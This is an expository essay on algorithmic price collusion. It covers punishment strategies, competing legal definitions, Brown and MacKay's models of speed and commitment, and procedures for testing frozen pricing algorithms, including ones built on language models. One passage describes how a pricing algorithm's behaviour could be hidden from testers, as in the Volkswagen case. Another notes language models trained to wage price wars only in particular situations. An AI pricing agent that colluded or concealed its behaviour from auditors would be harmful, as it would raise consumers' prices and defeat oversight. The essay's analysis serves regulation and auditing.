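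Simulated programs have also come close to the line. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes programs that punish a price cut for one period, then bring prices back up by matching each other at slightly higher levels. The study compares the price-cutter's profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the cut. At training step 10,000, the cut did not raise profit in 41% of cases, but the median gain was only 0.0012%. A court that asked only whether the gain was above zero would classify many such programs almost by chance. It would do better to ask whether the punishment takes back most of the initial gain.

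The larger difficulty is that δ is the rival's discount factor. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, point out that no punishment works on a firm that does not care about future profits. The same grim algorithm would therefore be illegal against a patient rival and legal against an impatient one, and its owner could not tell whether it was legal without knowing how the rival's program was set up.

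*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) argues that a legal definition must be unilateral, meaning that an algorithm can comply regardless of what other algorithms do. All four versions are unilateral because each is a condition on f alone. A deterrence requirement could be unilateral too if the law fixed one value of δ and one price cut for every test.

A unilateral definition, which one firm can meet alone, departs from economists' idea of collusion, in which several firms use the scheme. For example, a firm that uses tit-for-tat against a rival that always charges the low price will settle on that price and stay there, so customers pay the competitive price. The firm would still break a law that banned following and punishing.

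### Should credibility, intent or size matter?

Harrington's account of collusion requires a punishment to be credible as well as severe, so a legislature might prohibit only punishments that are both. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a standard test of credibility from game theory. A set of strategies is credible if, even after someone has cheated, no firm can gain by departing from its strategy for a single period and then returning to it.

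Both the grim punishment and the one-period punishment pass the test, because pricing low is the best response to a rival that prices low. A firm that skipped the one-period punishment would also delay the return to high prices.

Unless δ is exactly ⅔, tit-for-tat's threat to punish a price cut is either too weak to deter the cut or less profitable to carry out than to drop. Suppose both firms use tit-for-tat and firm I has just undercut. Firm II then prices low, while firm I copies firm II's last price and prices high. Firm II earns 6, then 1 when the roles reverse, then 6 again, and so on. If firm II ignored the cut and priced high, each firm would go back to earning 4. Over each pair of periods, punishing is worth 6 + δ and forgiving is worth 4 + 4δ, so punishing is at least as profitable only if δ is at most ⅔. But tit-for-tat deters undercutting only if δ is at least ⅔.

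A follow-and-punish law that also required deterrence and credibility would therefore prohibit almost nothing in this market. Credibility matters when economists predict how people will behave, because a manager may reconsider before starting a price war. But a program with a frozen tit-for-tat policy will price low after a cut even when forgiving it would earn more, and its rival can learn to expect this. There is little reason for the law to excuse such a threat for lacking credibility.

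The definition could include intent without any claim about what programs understand. Harrington suggests calling an algorithm "not collusive" if its price does not depend on rivals responding in a particular way. Such an algorithm would not, for example, keep its price high only because a cut would start a price war. This test concerns how an algorithm responds to the threat of retaliation, while the four versions concern whether it retaliates. It is also harder to apply, because f contains only past prices and current conditions, not why the program learned to keep its price high. An investigator would have to retrain the program against rivals that never retaliate and see whether it learned a lower price.

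Investigators can also infer intent from whether the punishment costs the punisher money. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the research, argues that only costly punishment is strong evidence that firms are trying to collude, because a firm that lowers its price to raise its own current profit may simply be competing. The review accepts that costless punishment may sometimes be enough to support collusion. It suggests that investigators then look for other signs, such as a firm passing up an obvious short-term gain from lowering its price.

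In the two-price market, this standard would permit every rule, because the low price always earns more current profit and so is never a sacrifice. The standard would matter if firm II could also charge an even lower price at which neither firm earns anything. One period of that price would cost an undercutter 4δ instead of 2δ, so even a one-period punishment would deter undercutting if δ were at least ½. The standard would prohibit this punishment because it would also cost firm II at least the 2 it could have earned by pricing low. A ban on costly punishment would rarely catch a competing firm, but algorithms could comply by punishing for longer at the competitive price, as the grim rule does.

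The size of the response is a better guide than intent or credibility, provided the court measures the whole response. The three reactive rules all charge the low price in the first period after a cut and differ only in later periods. Lengthening the punishment from two periods of low prices to three lowers the threshold for δ from about 0.62 to about 0.54, and longer punishments bring it closer to the grim rule's ½. A punishment can also work without being as harsh as possible. In the experiment on the Oxford Law Blogs, the rival's cut was unprofitable even though the punishing program did not lower its price all the way to the competitive level.

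Calvano and colleagues look instead at whether the low prices end. They argue that a temporary price war followed by a return to the old prices serves to support high prices. The one-period rule fits this description well. But after a cut, prices never recover if both firms use the grim rule, and the firms take turns undercutting each other forever if both use tit-for-tat. A law that banned a reaction only if prices later recovered would leave both of these rules legal.

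A court could avoid these gaps by measuring how much of the rival's gain from a price cut the response takes back. The law would specify a price cut, a value of δ and a number of periods, and it would prohibit any algorithm whose response took back more than a stated share of the gain. With δ at 0.9 and ten periods, the rival gains 2 from the cut, then loses 11.7 of long-run profit under the grim rule, 2.7 under tit-for-tat and 1.8 under the one-period rule. A threshold of 80% of the gain, or 1.6, would catch all three, regardless of whether the algorithm follows price rises or why it responds. The court would need an estimate of the rival's profits, which it cannot get from the algorithm. It would also need to know how much of the gain an ordinary competitor takes back when it lowers its price only to protect its own sales.

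## Do competitive algorithms react to rivals in the same way?

A competing seller also lowers its price when a rival does, because otherwise it would lose too many customers. To see how far it goes, take a market in which two firms sell similar but not identical products at zero cost. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells this many units per period:

1 − p + 0.5r

Its current profit is p(1 − p + 0.5r), which is greatest where 1 − 2p + 0.5r = 0. The best response for current profit is therefore

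p = 0.5 + 0.25r

If both firms use this formula, they settle at 0.667, the competitive price, and earn 0.444 each. If they chose one price together to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 1 and earn 0.5 each.

An algorithm that uses the formula moves its price in the same direction as the rival's, by a quarter as much. If both prices start at 0.667, it lowers its price to 0.642 when the rival cuts to 0.567, and raises it to 0.692 when the rival goes up to 0.767. Its owner is responding to demand, not trying to influence anyone, because the firm gains customers and can charge more when the rival raises its price, and loses customers when the rival cuts it.

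### Which definitions catch an ordinary competitor?

The follow-and-punish version of the prohibited property covers this algorithm, because the algorithm lowers its price after a rival's cut and raises it after a rival's rise. A ban on any dependence covers it too. The price-matching version does not, since the algorithm moves its price only a quarter as far as its rival does. The stronger-reaction version doesn't cover it either, since the algorithm responds equally to cuts and rises. However, if the manufacturer printed a maximum price of 0.667 on the packet, the algorithm could still follow cuts but not rises, and the stronger-reaction version would cover it.

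In most models of demand that economists fit to real markets, a firm's most profitable price rises with its rival's price. Harrington calls reacting to a rival in this way "legitimate interdependence". The follow-and-punish version would therefore catch nearly every competing algorithm that takes account of rivals' prices, and among such algorithms its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

A better test measures how much of a rival's gain the algorithm takes back. Suppose an examiner starts both firms at a price of 1 and has the rival cut its price to 0.75 for one period. The rival earns 0.5625 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.0625. The table shows how much it then loses over ten periods, with profits discounted by a factor of δ = 0.9 per period.

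| Algorithm's rule | Its price after the cut | Its price without the cut | Share of the gain taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.6875 for one period | 0.75 | 45% |
| Copy the rival's last price | 0.75 for one period | 1 | 180% |
| Grim | 0.667 from then on | 1 | about 520% |

In the first two rows, the rival goes back to 1 after its cut. In the third, it also charges 0.667, because it would lose more by going back to 1 alone. The best-response algorithm moves away from the price of 1 whether or not the rival cuts, so only the difference between 0.75 and 0.6875 counts as a reaction to the cut.

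A threshold of 80% would separate the competitor from the other two, but the result depends on the size of the test cut. If the rival cuts to 0.6 instead, it gains only 0.04, and the competitor's reaction takes back 0.045, or about 112% of that gain, so the competitor would be found guilty. A law that fixed one test cut for every market would convict competitors in some markets, so the examiner needs to know something about demand before choosing the cut.

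### Can a regulator compare the algorithm with the best response?

A regulator could ask directly whether an algorithm reacts more strongly than the best response. Suppose a firm with unit cost c sells a − bp + dr. Its best response is

p = (a + bc + dr) / (2b)

A competitive algorithm therefore changes its price by a fraction d/(2b) of any change in its rival's price, where d measures how strongly the firm's sales respond to the rival's price and b how strongly they respond to its own. Cost and the overall level of demand affect the price but not this fraction, so the regulator needs only the ratio of d to b. If sales respond more strongly to the firm's own price, the fraction is always below a half. An algorithm that matches its rival's price changes one for one then reacts at least twice as strongly as any competitive algorithm would.

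This comparison works only if demand is a straight line. When two products are identical and every customer buys the cheaper one, the best response to a price of $10 is $9.99, as long as that covers the firm's cost. A competing algorithm would then follow its rival's price raises and cuts almost penny for penny. Harrington's two online booksellers sell identical products, so the comparison would be least useful in a market like theirs.

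Comparing price levels is even harder because cost and total demand also matter. If the true cost in the example is 0.1, competing firms charge 0.733. A regulator who believes the cost is zero expects 0.667 and wrongly infers a 10% overcharge. The firms know their costs better than the regulator does, and such a law would give a colluding firm a reason to overstate them.

### Other innocent reasons to follow a rival

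A firm may follow its rival more closely than the formula suggests because the rival's price reveals information about demand. Suppose each firm sells A − p + 0.5r, where A is the strength of demand, which varies and which only the rival knows. A rival that prices competitively charges A/1.5, so an algorithm that sees the price r can infer that A is 1.5r. Its best response, 0.5A + 0.25r, then equals r.

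This algorithm matches its rival's price increases and cuts, although it is designed only to maximise current profit. It does the same if the unknown quantity is a cost that both firms share. For this reason, a small petrol station without good data on wholesale prices might sensibly copy a large chain's prices.

The algorithm would still react this way if an examiner held cost fixed during a test, because it treats the rival's price as information about cost. To prevent the reaction, the examiner would have to give the algorithm the true cost separately, and a simple algorithm may have no input for it.

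Some pricing rules follow rivals for no good reason. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe how two sellers' rules raised the price of a book on Amazon to nearly $24 million. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. Both rules follow rises and cuts, so a law against follow-and-punish rules would ban them, but neither seller could profit from a price that nobody would pay.

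Retailers also promise to match any lower price that a customer finds elsewhere. A firm with such a promise that charges 0.667 would cut its price to 0.567 if its rival did, although its best response is to cut only to 0.642. A comparison with the best response would flag the firm as overreacting. The retailer may have made the promise to reassure shoppers, but that is a poor reason to exempt a price-matching rule, because the promise also discourages price cuts. When both firms charge 1, a firm that cuts to 0.75 earns 0.5625 if its rival stays at 1 but only 0.469 if its rival matches at once. Brown and MacKay cite laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson in which people who used automated price matching earned more than people who set prices by hand.

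### When competitive reactions raise prices

Even the plain best-response algorithm raises prices if its rival knows about it and cannot reprice as quickly. Suppose the rival sets its price first and expects the algorithm to respond at once. At a price of r, the rival earns

r(1 − r + 0.5(0.5 + 0.25r)) = r(1.25 − 0.875r)

The rival's profit is greatest at r = 0.714, and the algorithm then charges 0.679, so both prices are above 0.667. The rival charges more because it knows that the algorithm will also raise its price, so it will lose fewer customers. Profit rises from 0.444 to 0.460 for the firm using the algorithm and to 0.446 for the rival. The rival has no reason to buy faster software, because prices would return to 0.667 if both firms repriced at the same moments.

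Nobody has punished anyone in this example. A law against reward-punishment schemes would either allow the higher prices or, if it used the follow-and-punish version, prohibit a firm from maximising its current profit.

Brown and MacKay found large differences in pricing speed at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They collected these retailers' online prices for allergy drugs every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the five changed prices at any hour of the week, one only in the early morning, and two only in the first hours of Sunday. The study does not identify which retailer followed which schedule.

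To test whether the fast retailers reacted to the slow ones, Brown and MacKay compared weeks when a slow retailer changed a product's price on Sunday with weeks when it did not. After a change, the fastest retailer made about 0.8 extra price changes to the same product within 72 hours, compared with an average of 5.7. The other fast retailer made 0.3 extra changes, compared with an average of 0.9. Neither made extra changes before Sunday, as they usually would have if a common shock to cost or demand had moved all the prices. This is good evidence that the fast retailers reacted, but the comparison counts price changes regardless of direction, so it cannot show whether they followed, undercut or punished the slow ones.

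The same products cost about 10% more at the retailer that repriced daily than at the fastest one, and about 30% more at the retailers that repriced on Sundays. This order fits the model, in which the slow firm charges more. The size of the gap probably has other causes too, since the slow firm in the two-firm example charges only 5% more than the fast one. Brown and MacKay also fitted a model of demand to the retailers' prices and market shares. In their simulation, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with simultaneous pricing. These figures depend on the model's accuracy, because nobody observed the same retailers pricing at the same speed.

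Prices can go higher when both firms use fast algorithms. Firms usually rewrite their pricing rules much less often than the rules change prices, so each firm is committed to its rule for a while. Suppose both algorithms start from a common price and match a fixed share b of any change in the other's price. If they react immediately, neither firm can gain by moving away from a common price of 2/(3 − b).

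| Share of the other's change that each firm follows | Price that the rules support |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 0.727 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

Brown and MacKay prove more generally that simple linear rules can support any price up to the one that maximises joint profit. The rules in the table differ only in one number, and no value of that number clearly separates competition from collusion. A regulator who read all of both firms' code would still need an estimate of demand to know whether their prices were too high.

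### Can one firm force prices up?

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) model a market in which one firm can reprice faster than its rival and commit to a pricing strategy. The rival considers only current profit, which rules out ordinary collusion.

The fast firm chooses a target price for itself and one for its rival. If the rival charges its target, the algorithm charges the fast firm's target. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm switches to its best response to that price before the rival can reprice. In the example market, the rival can always earn 0.446 by ignoring its target and charging 0.714. The fast firm therefore picks the pair of targets that earns it the most while leaving the rival with 0.446.

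The table applies this model to the example market, assuming that reactions are instant and the commitment is complete.

| What the fast firm has | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Commitment only | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Speed only | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Both | 0.965 | 1.062 | 0.546 | 0.446 |

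With both advantages, the fast firm earns more than the 0.5 it would get in a cartel. It pushes the rival's price above 1 to win over some of the rival's customers. In Brown and MacKay's own example, the competitive price is 1 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2, but the two firms end up at 1.93 and 2.15. Consumers in that example are worse off than under a cartel. The effect weakens as the number of slow rivals grows, but with ten of them prices were still 18% above the competitive level.

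This algorithm would fall outside several of the proposed definitions. It sets the same price as the competitive best-response algorithm unless the rival charges 1.062. An examiner who started both firms at 1 and then moved the rival to 0.9 and 1.1 would therefore record the competitive prices of 0.75, 0.725 and 0.775. To detect the difference, the examiner would have to start from the prices the firms actually charge. From there, if the rival cuts its price by 0.01, the algorithm drops its own from 0.965 to about 0.76. A rise of 0.01 has almost the same effect, so the follow-and-punish definition would not cover it even then.

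A ban on costly punishment would also fail, because the best response is by definition the most profitable reply at that moment. The clearest sign is the algorithm's price when nobody is being punished. While the rival charges 1.062, the algorithm charges 0.965 and earns 0.546, although it could earn 0.586 by charging 0.766. A regulator who knew the demand could detect this by comparing the algorithm's price with the best response.

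An algorithm can raise prices even if the rival does not know it exists. Brown and MacKay also model a slow firm that only experiments with its own price and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. The fast firm's algorithm charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price, and in the example market the most profitable fraction is 10/11. The rival's experiments lead it to a price of 0.917, and the algorithm charges 0.833. The rule raises both prices by at least 25% here, even though it always undercuts the rival by about 9%. The rival learned quickly in the paper's simulations, taking about 20 periods in one example. The paper is theoretical and does not show that any retailer has used such a rule.

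### How vendors sell repricing tools

Small merchants can buy repricing software instead of writing their own, and vendors promote the same two advantages, speed and commitment. Brown and MacKay quote one vendor whose software updates prices hourly in the basic version and reacts to competitors within 90 seconds in the premium version. Other vendors invite merchants to "set it and forget it", in effect promising commitment.

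Some vendors advertise more openly that their tools raise prices. *How Algorithms on Amazon “Look to Raise Prices 24/7”*, an opinion article in The Sling, quotes advertisements for Amazon sellers' tools that promise to "avoid price wars" and to look for chances to raise prices around the clock. One vendor, BQool, says its algorithm matches the Buy Box price and then increases it. The Buy Box is the offer Amazon displays most prominently when several merchants sell the same product, and about 80% of purchases go through it.

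A merchant who raised its price would normally lose the Buy Box to a cheaper one, but Amazon rotates the box among merchants with similar prices. The Sling argues that this lets merchants wait for their turn instead of undercutting each other, and calls the result tacit collusion.

The rotation may also make matching a rival's price the most profitable choice in the short run. Suppose two merchants each pay $10 for an item that 100 people a day will buy, and the first charges $12.50. If the cheaper merchant wins every sale, the second merchant earns $249 a day by charging $12.49 and $125 by matching. If the merchants take equal turns despite a one-cent difference, undercutting earns $124.50 and matching earns $125, so even a merchant that ignored future profits would match. Banning its algorithm would punish the merchant for responding to Amazon's rules, and changing how Amazon rotates the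 box might do more to lower prices.

Advertisements show what vendors think merchants want, but they are weak evidence of what the software achieves. The Sling's main example comes from a marketing agency, BellaVix, which says it raised the price of a skin cream from $59.99 to $79.99 while keeping the Buy Box. A promotional case study of one product gives little evidence of how often such increases succeed.

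### Simpler rules and their costs

A legislature could avoid classifying reactions by barring algorithms from using rivals' prices at all. In the example market, a slow rival would then gain nothing by setting a high price for the algorithm to follow, and both firms would do best at 0.667. The ban would cost a competing firm little there. If its rival cut to 0.567, staying at 0.667 instead of moving to 0.642 would lower the firm's profit by about 0.15%.

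A firm that cannot see rivals' prices loses much more when products are nearly identical, because most of its customers may leave before it responds to a rival's cut. Shoppers would also miss out on the price cut the firm would have made in response. Firms that use rivals' prices to learn about cost or demand would set worse prices, which could be higher or lower.

The ban would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to inspect every algorithm's inputs, and an algorithm can often infer a rival's price from its own firm's sales. In the example, a firm that charges p and sells q units can calculate that its rival's price is 2(q − 1 + p). The ban also wouldn't cover the learning algorithms that arrive at high prices without seeing rivals' prices.

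The other simple rule limits how often firms may change their prices, for example by requiring all of them to reprice once a day at the same time. The regulator would only have to record when prices changed. In the example market, the fast firm would lose its speed advantage and keep at most its commitment, so prices would fall from 0.965 and 1.062 to 0.714 and 0.679.

Firms would have to wait until the next day to respond to an unexpected change in cost or demand. They could still plan for predictable changes, such as rush hour for a taxi service, if the law let them publish a schedule of prices in advance. The regulator would have to choose the interval between price changes for each market, and a poor choice could cost consumers more than it saved them.

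Governments have tried such limits on petrol stations, though mainly to make prices steadier and easier to compare. Besides Western Australia's 24-hour rule, Austria has since 2009 let stations raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time. Petrol prices fell in Austria after the change, even though stations could still retaliate immediately against a rival's cut. Western Australia's rule showed no significant effect on prices. A study by Byrne and colleagues, which Brown and MacKay cite, deals more directly with unequal speed. It examined a petrol market in which a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly seeing and answering its rivals' prices, and found that differences in pricing frequency raised prices.

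Online platforms could set their own limits on pricing algorithms, but they may not want to. In Brown and MacKay's model, a platform gives no seller an advantage in speed or commitment if it values consumers' interests at least as much as sellers' profits. If it cares mainly about sellers' profits, it lets some sellers react faster than others. A platform that sells its own products has a reason to keep the fastest algorithm for itself.

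Limiting firms to one price change a day would do little against ordinary reward-punishment schemes. Under the grim rule, two firms in the example market can sustain a price of 1 if δ is at least about 0.53. For a firm that reprices once a day and discounts profits by 10% a year, δ is about 0.9997. Such firms could punish each other's price cuts the next day, so a legislature that set this limit would still need a way to detect punishment.

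## How could a regulator test a pricing algorithm without reading its code?

Harrington's proposal depends on dynamic testing, which means running an algorithm on chosen inputs. The alternative is static testing, which means inspecting the program without running it. Static testing works only for programs that store their pricing rule in a form a person can read.

### Reading a table and reading a network

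When two Q-learning programs choose among 15 prices and remember what both firms charged in the previous period, each program can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its table therefore has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries. The code that fills in the table is short and is the same whatever the program has learned, so an investigator would look at the entries instead. As in the two-price market, she finds the price with the highest entry in each row, which gives her a list of 225 prices. To see how the program reacts to a price cut, she compares its price in the row where both firms charged $10 with its price in the row where its own firm charged $10 and the rival charged $9.

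Instead of a table, a neural network uses stored numbers called weights. It multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over several layers. A small network with four inputs, two layers of 256 units and 15 possible prices has about 71,000 weights. Their number is only part of the difficulty. An investigator can interpret a table entry by itself because it concerns one price in one situation, whereas a single weight can affect the price in almost every situation. No group of weights therefore corresponds to "what happens after the rival cuts its price". To find out how the network responds to a price cut, she has to put in the numbers and calculate the answer, which amounts to running the program.

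Static testing would also require experts to study the code in detail, and disclosing the code could leak the developer's trade secrets, as Hartline, Long and Zhang point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, describe a less intrusive arrangement in which the authority sees neither the code nor the training data but can query the frozen policy for its price in any situation. With a small table, the authority loses no information, because 225 queries produce the same list of prices as reading the entries.

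### The procedure

Suppose the law prohibits any algorithm whose response takes back at least 80% of what a rival gains from a price cut, unless an ordinary best response would take back as much. An examiner could test for this as follows:

1. Obtain a frozen copy of the algorithm, with learning and experimentation switched off. Find out what inputs it uses and how many past periods it remembers.
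2. Fix cost and demand at values the firm has recently faced.
3. Feed in the prices the firms have actually been charging, for as many periods as the algorithm remembers. Let it run on while the rival's price stays the same, and record its prices as the baseline.
4. Start again from the same point, lower only the rival's price for one period, and then return it to its old level.
5. Record the algorithm's price in each of the next ten periods and subtract the baseline.
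6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a price rise of the same size.
7. Calculate how much profit the response to the cut costs the rival. Compare this with the rival's gain from the cut and with what a best-responding algorithm would have cost it.
8. Repeat for cuts of several sizes and for a representative range of costs and demand conditions.
9. Flag the algorithm if, under every estimate of demand that the data support, its response takes back at least 80% of the gain and more than a best response would. Clear it if it fails one of these conditions under every estimate. Otherwise, record the result as unresolved.

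In step 1, the examiner must also check that the copy matches the policy the firm uses in the market, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn note. She could feed the copy the inputs from the firm's records and check that it produces the prices the firm posted. This check covers only the situations in the records, which may not include a price cut.

The baseline in step 3 has to be a separate run, so that the examiner does not mistake a price fall that would have happened anyway for retaliation. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running simulated market, force one seller to cut its price in the copy, and leave the original alone. They count only the difference between the two markets. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, the other might charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original. That rival has matched the cut in full.

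If the algorithm also uses its own firm's sales, an examiner who simulates a rival's price cut also has to reduce those sales by the amount the demand estimate implies, because a real cut would reduce them. Otherwise, an algorithm that detects price cuts through lost sales would appear not to react.

She also has to decide what the rival does after its cut. In step 4 the rival goes back to its old price, so the result depends only on the algorithm under test. If she has both firms' algorithms, she can let the rival's own program take over after the forced cut, as Tran and Yu do. That better predicts what would happen in this market, but the result then also depends on the rival's software, which the tested firm cannot control.

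An examiner should try the procedure on programs whose goals are known before relying on it. Tran and Yu used agents they had told to punish, which the test should catch, and agents whose only goal was current profit, which it should clear. They also ran pairs of copies with no price cut to see how far the two drifted apart by chance.

### An invented probe

In the earlier example market, a firm sells 1 − p + 0.5r units at zero cost, and the competitive price is 0.667. Both firms have been charging 0.90. An examiner tests two algorithms, A and B, each against a rival that changes its price to 0.80 or 1.00 for one period and then returns to 0.90. If the rival does not change its price, both algorithms stay at 0.90.

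| Periods after the change | A after the cut | A after the rise | B after the cut | B after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The rival earns 0.520 instead of 0.495 in the period when it cuts its price, a gain of 0.025. In each later period, it loses 0.0045 for every 0.01 by which the algorithm's price is below 0.90. If the rival discounts profits by a factor of 0.9 per period, A's response costs it 0.132, more than five times its gain, and B's response costs it 0.024, or 96% of the gain. A best-responding algorithm would lower its price by 0.025 for one period, which would cost the rival about 40% of its gain.

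On these figures, the examiner would flag both algorithms. But she has assumed that she knows how strongly each firm's sales depend on the other's price. Suppose that her sales data only place this number between 0.4 and 0.6. Both the rival's gain and its later loss depend on it, so she has to repeat the calculation:

| Effect of the other firm's price on sales | Best response takes back | A takes back | B takes back |
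|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 310% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 527% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 91% | 989% | 179% |

A meets both conditions in every row, so the examiner flags it. B meets them in the second and third rows but falls short of 80% in the first, so its result is unresolved. In the last row, only the comparison with a best response would clear an innocent competitor.

The reaction to the price rise helps to interpret the two results. A lowers its price by 0.15 after the cut but raises it by only 0.02 after the rise, so it is doing more than following its rival. B changes its price by 0.05 after the cut and 0.04 after the rise. One would expect this both from a seller that uses its rival's price as a clue to demand and from a weak form of tit-for-tat, so reacting equally to cuts and rises is not a defence under the decision rule.

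The examiner could narrow the doubt about B by using better sales data to rule out some of the rows. If B has an input for information about demand, she could also give it accurate information and see whether it reacts less to the rival. If the result remained unresolved, an agency that bore the burden of proof would have to drop the case. A firm that got the same result when checking its own software might prefer to retrain the software.

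### How much of an algorithm can a test cover?

Harrington cites two limits on dynamic testing from Desai and Kroll, who wrote about using software testing for legal purposes. There may be far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a program that learns may change between the disputed conduct and the test.

If each of n firms chooses among m prices and the algorithm remembers the last l periods, its input can be any of m^(nl) price histories, a number that grows exponentially with n and l.

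| Possible prices | Firms | Periods remembered | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 225 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 50,625 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 | about 11.4 million |
| 1,001 | 2 | 2 | about 1 trillion |

The last row is for two sellers that can charge any whole number of cents from $5 to $15. Every row is for one level of cost and one level of demand, so ten levels of each would multiply the numbers by 100.

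An examiner can sometimes test every situation, even when there are millions. If the algorithm can answer 1,000 questions a second, testing 11.4 million situations would take a little over three hours. Testing a trillion would take about 32 years, so for realistic prices an examiner has to choose which situations to test.

Harrington replies that if the property concerns reactions to rivals, a regulator may need to vary only rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. This takes far fewer probes. In the three-firm market, changing the two rivals' prices one at a time, from the current price to each of the 14 others, takes 28 probes. Repeating them under 50 combinations of cost and demand takes 1,400.

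Eschenbaum and Meylahn add that very large sets of situations are a problem for the learning algorithm too. A program cannot learn a separate price for each of a trillion histories, so it will probably use a simpler description of the market. If it used only its own last price and the lowest price any rival charged, for instance, there would again be 225 situations. But the examiner would have to know which description the program used, and in a neural network that description is part of what the network has learned, so nobody can simply look it up.

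Harrington's shortcut can also miss a reaction that depends on more than one changed price, such as a price war that starts only after a rival has undercut twice. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their one-period test could miss a strategy that punishes only large or persistent cuts. An examiner can test for such cases only if she thinks to add them to her list.

A regulator could also test the algorithm in randomly chosen situations. If the algorithm punishes in one situation out of 1,000, the probability that n random tests all miss the punishment is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3,000. In general, a 95% chance of finding behavior that occurs in a fraction f of situations requires about 3/f random tests.

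However, random probing is a poor way to find ordinary retaliation, because few possible histories show a rival cutting its price from a stable level. Suppose that all three firms have been charging the tenth-lowest of the 15 prices, and that one of the tested firm's two rivals then switches to one of the nine lower prices. Only 18 of the 11.4 million possible histories fit this description. An examiner would need about 1.9 million random probes to be 95% sure of hitting at least one, but could test all 18 directly in less than a second. Random probes are useful mainly as a supplement, to look for reactions that nobody anticipated.

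A test's result also depends on the starting price. In one experiment, Tran and Yu forced small language models to start price wars during training. In three of four runs, copies of the resulting model waged a price war only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. At the price the copies settled on, they matched a cut only once, and undercutting was profitable. A test starting at that price would have missed the price war but correctly shown that nothing deterred price cuts there.

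*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. This is a bigger problem for certifying an algorithm's good behaviour than for prosecuting a firm. An agency that finds repeated retaliation at prices the firms actually charged has its evidence, whatever the algorithm does in other cases. But a firm whose algorithm passes 1,400 probes has shown only that it did not retaliate in those cases.

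Testing many situations can also produce false alarms. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, a policy may respond arbitrarily in situations it rarely encountered in training. If one probe out of 1,400 leads to a sharp price drop, the examiner should try slightly larger and smaller cuts from the same starting point. A learned punishment will probably appear in several of these probes, while an accident of training may appear in only one.

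### Is it still the same algorithm?

A frozen copy records the policy on one day. Harrington accepts that the current policy may differ greatly from the earlier policies whose prices made an agency suspicious, but argues that a learning algorithm may constantly adjust its pricing rule and still be fairly stable in the respects that matter.

A program that has almost stopped experimenting plausibly behaves the same in a test as it did when it set the suspicious prices, but an agency cannot assume this. If the programs in the early simulations had repriced every minute, they would have learned to collude in about 115 days on average. An agency that obtained its copy a year after the suspicious prices might therefore find a punishment that the program did not use at the time, or miss one that it did.

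A law could reduce this problem by requiring firms to save dated copies of their algorithms, along with the inputs and prices for each day. The agency could then test the copy from the period in dispute, and test earlier and later copies to see when the reaction appeared. Keeping these records would probably be cheap for a firm that runs its own small program. They would not cover conduct from before the requirement took effect.

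Freezing the policy also hides reactions that happen only through learning. Suppose an algorithm ignores its rival's price but gradually learns to charge less when its profits fall. Its frozen copy would not respond to a price cut, although in the market a long-lasting cut would eventually bring its price down. The examiner could look for this by leaving learning on in a simulated market and running the test many times. She would restore the same saved copy before each run so that earlier runs don't change the algorithm she is testing.

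### Test inputs and real inputs

Hartline, Long and Zhang object that the inputs an algorithm receives in use may differ greatly from those a regulator expects. A hotel's algorithm might take account of local events, cancellations and customer searches as well as prices. A regulator who set all of these to their averages would test the algorithm under conditions that never occur. She can avoid much of this problem by starting from complete records of real days and changing only the rival's price and whatever follows from it, such as sales.

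The simulated rival can also be unrealistic. Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched Q-learning programs that had learned in pairs with programs from other pairs. The average collusion index, computed from profits, was 0.65 for the original pairs and 0.14 for the new ones. A learned policy may therefore support high prices only with the rival it learned against. A regulator that tested an algorithm against a standard opponent in a standard market could miss collusion in the algorithm's own market.

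*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* raises the harder problem that a firm could deliberately hide an algorithm's behaviour from a tester. The paper cites Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they performed on the road. Realistic inputs make such deception more difficult, and investigators can compare test results with records of the prices the algorithm posted. A legislature could also punish deception separately and more severely than the pricing itself. None of these measures would guarantee that an examiner noticed the deception. Hartline, Long and Zhang prefer to audit data that the algorithm collects while in use, which avoids artificial inputs.

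### Pricing agents built on language models

A firm can also use a large language model to set its prices. Each period, the firm's software sends the model a text prompt containing the firm's goal, its costs and recent prices, and the model replies with a price. Nobody can read the pricing rule from the model's weights, so dynamic testing is again the obvious method. The examiner follows the same procedure, but it is less clear what they have to freeze.

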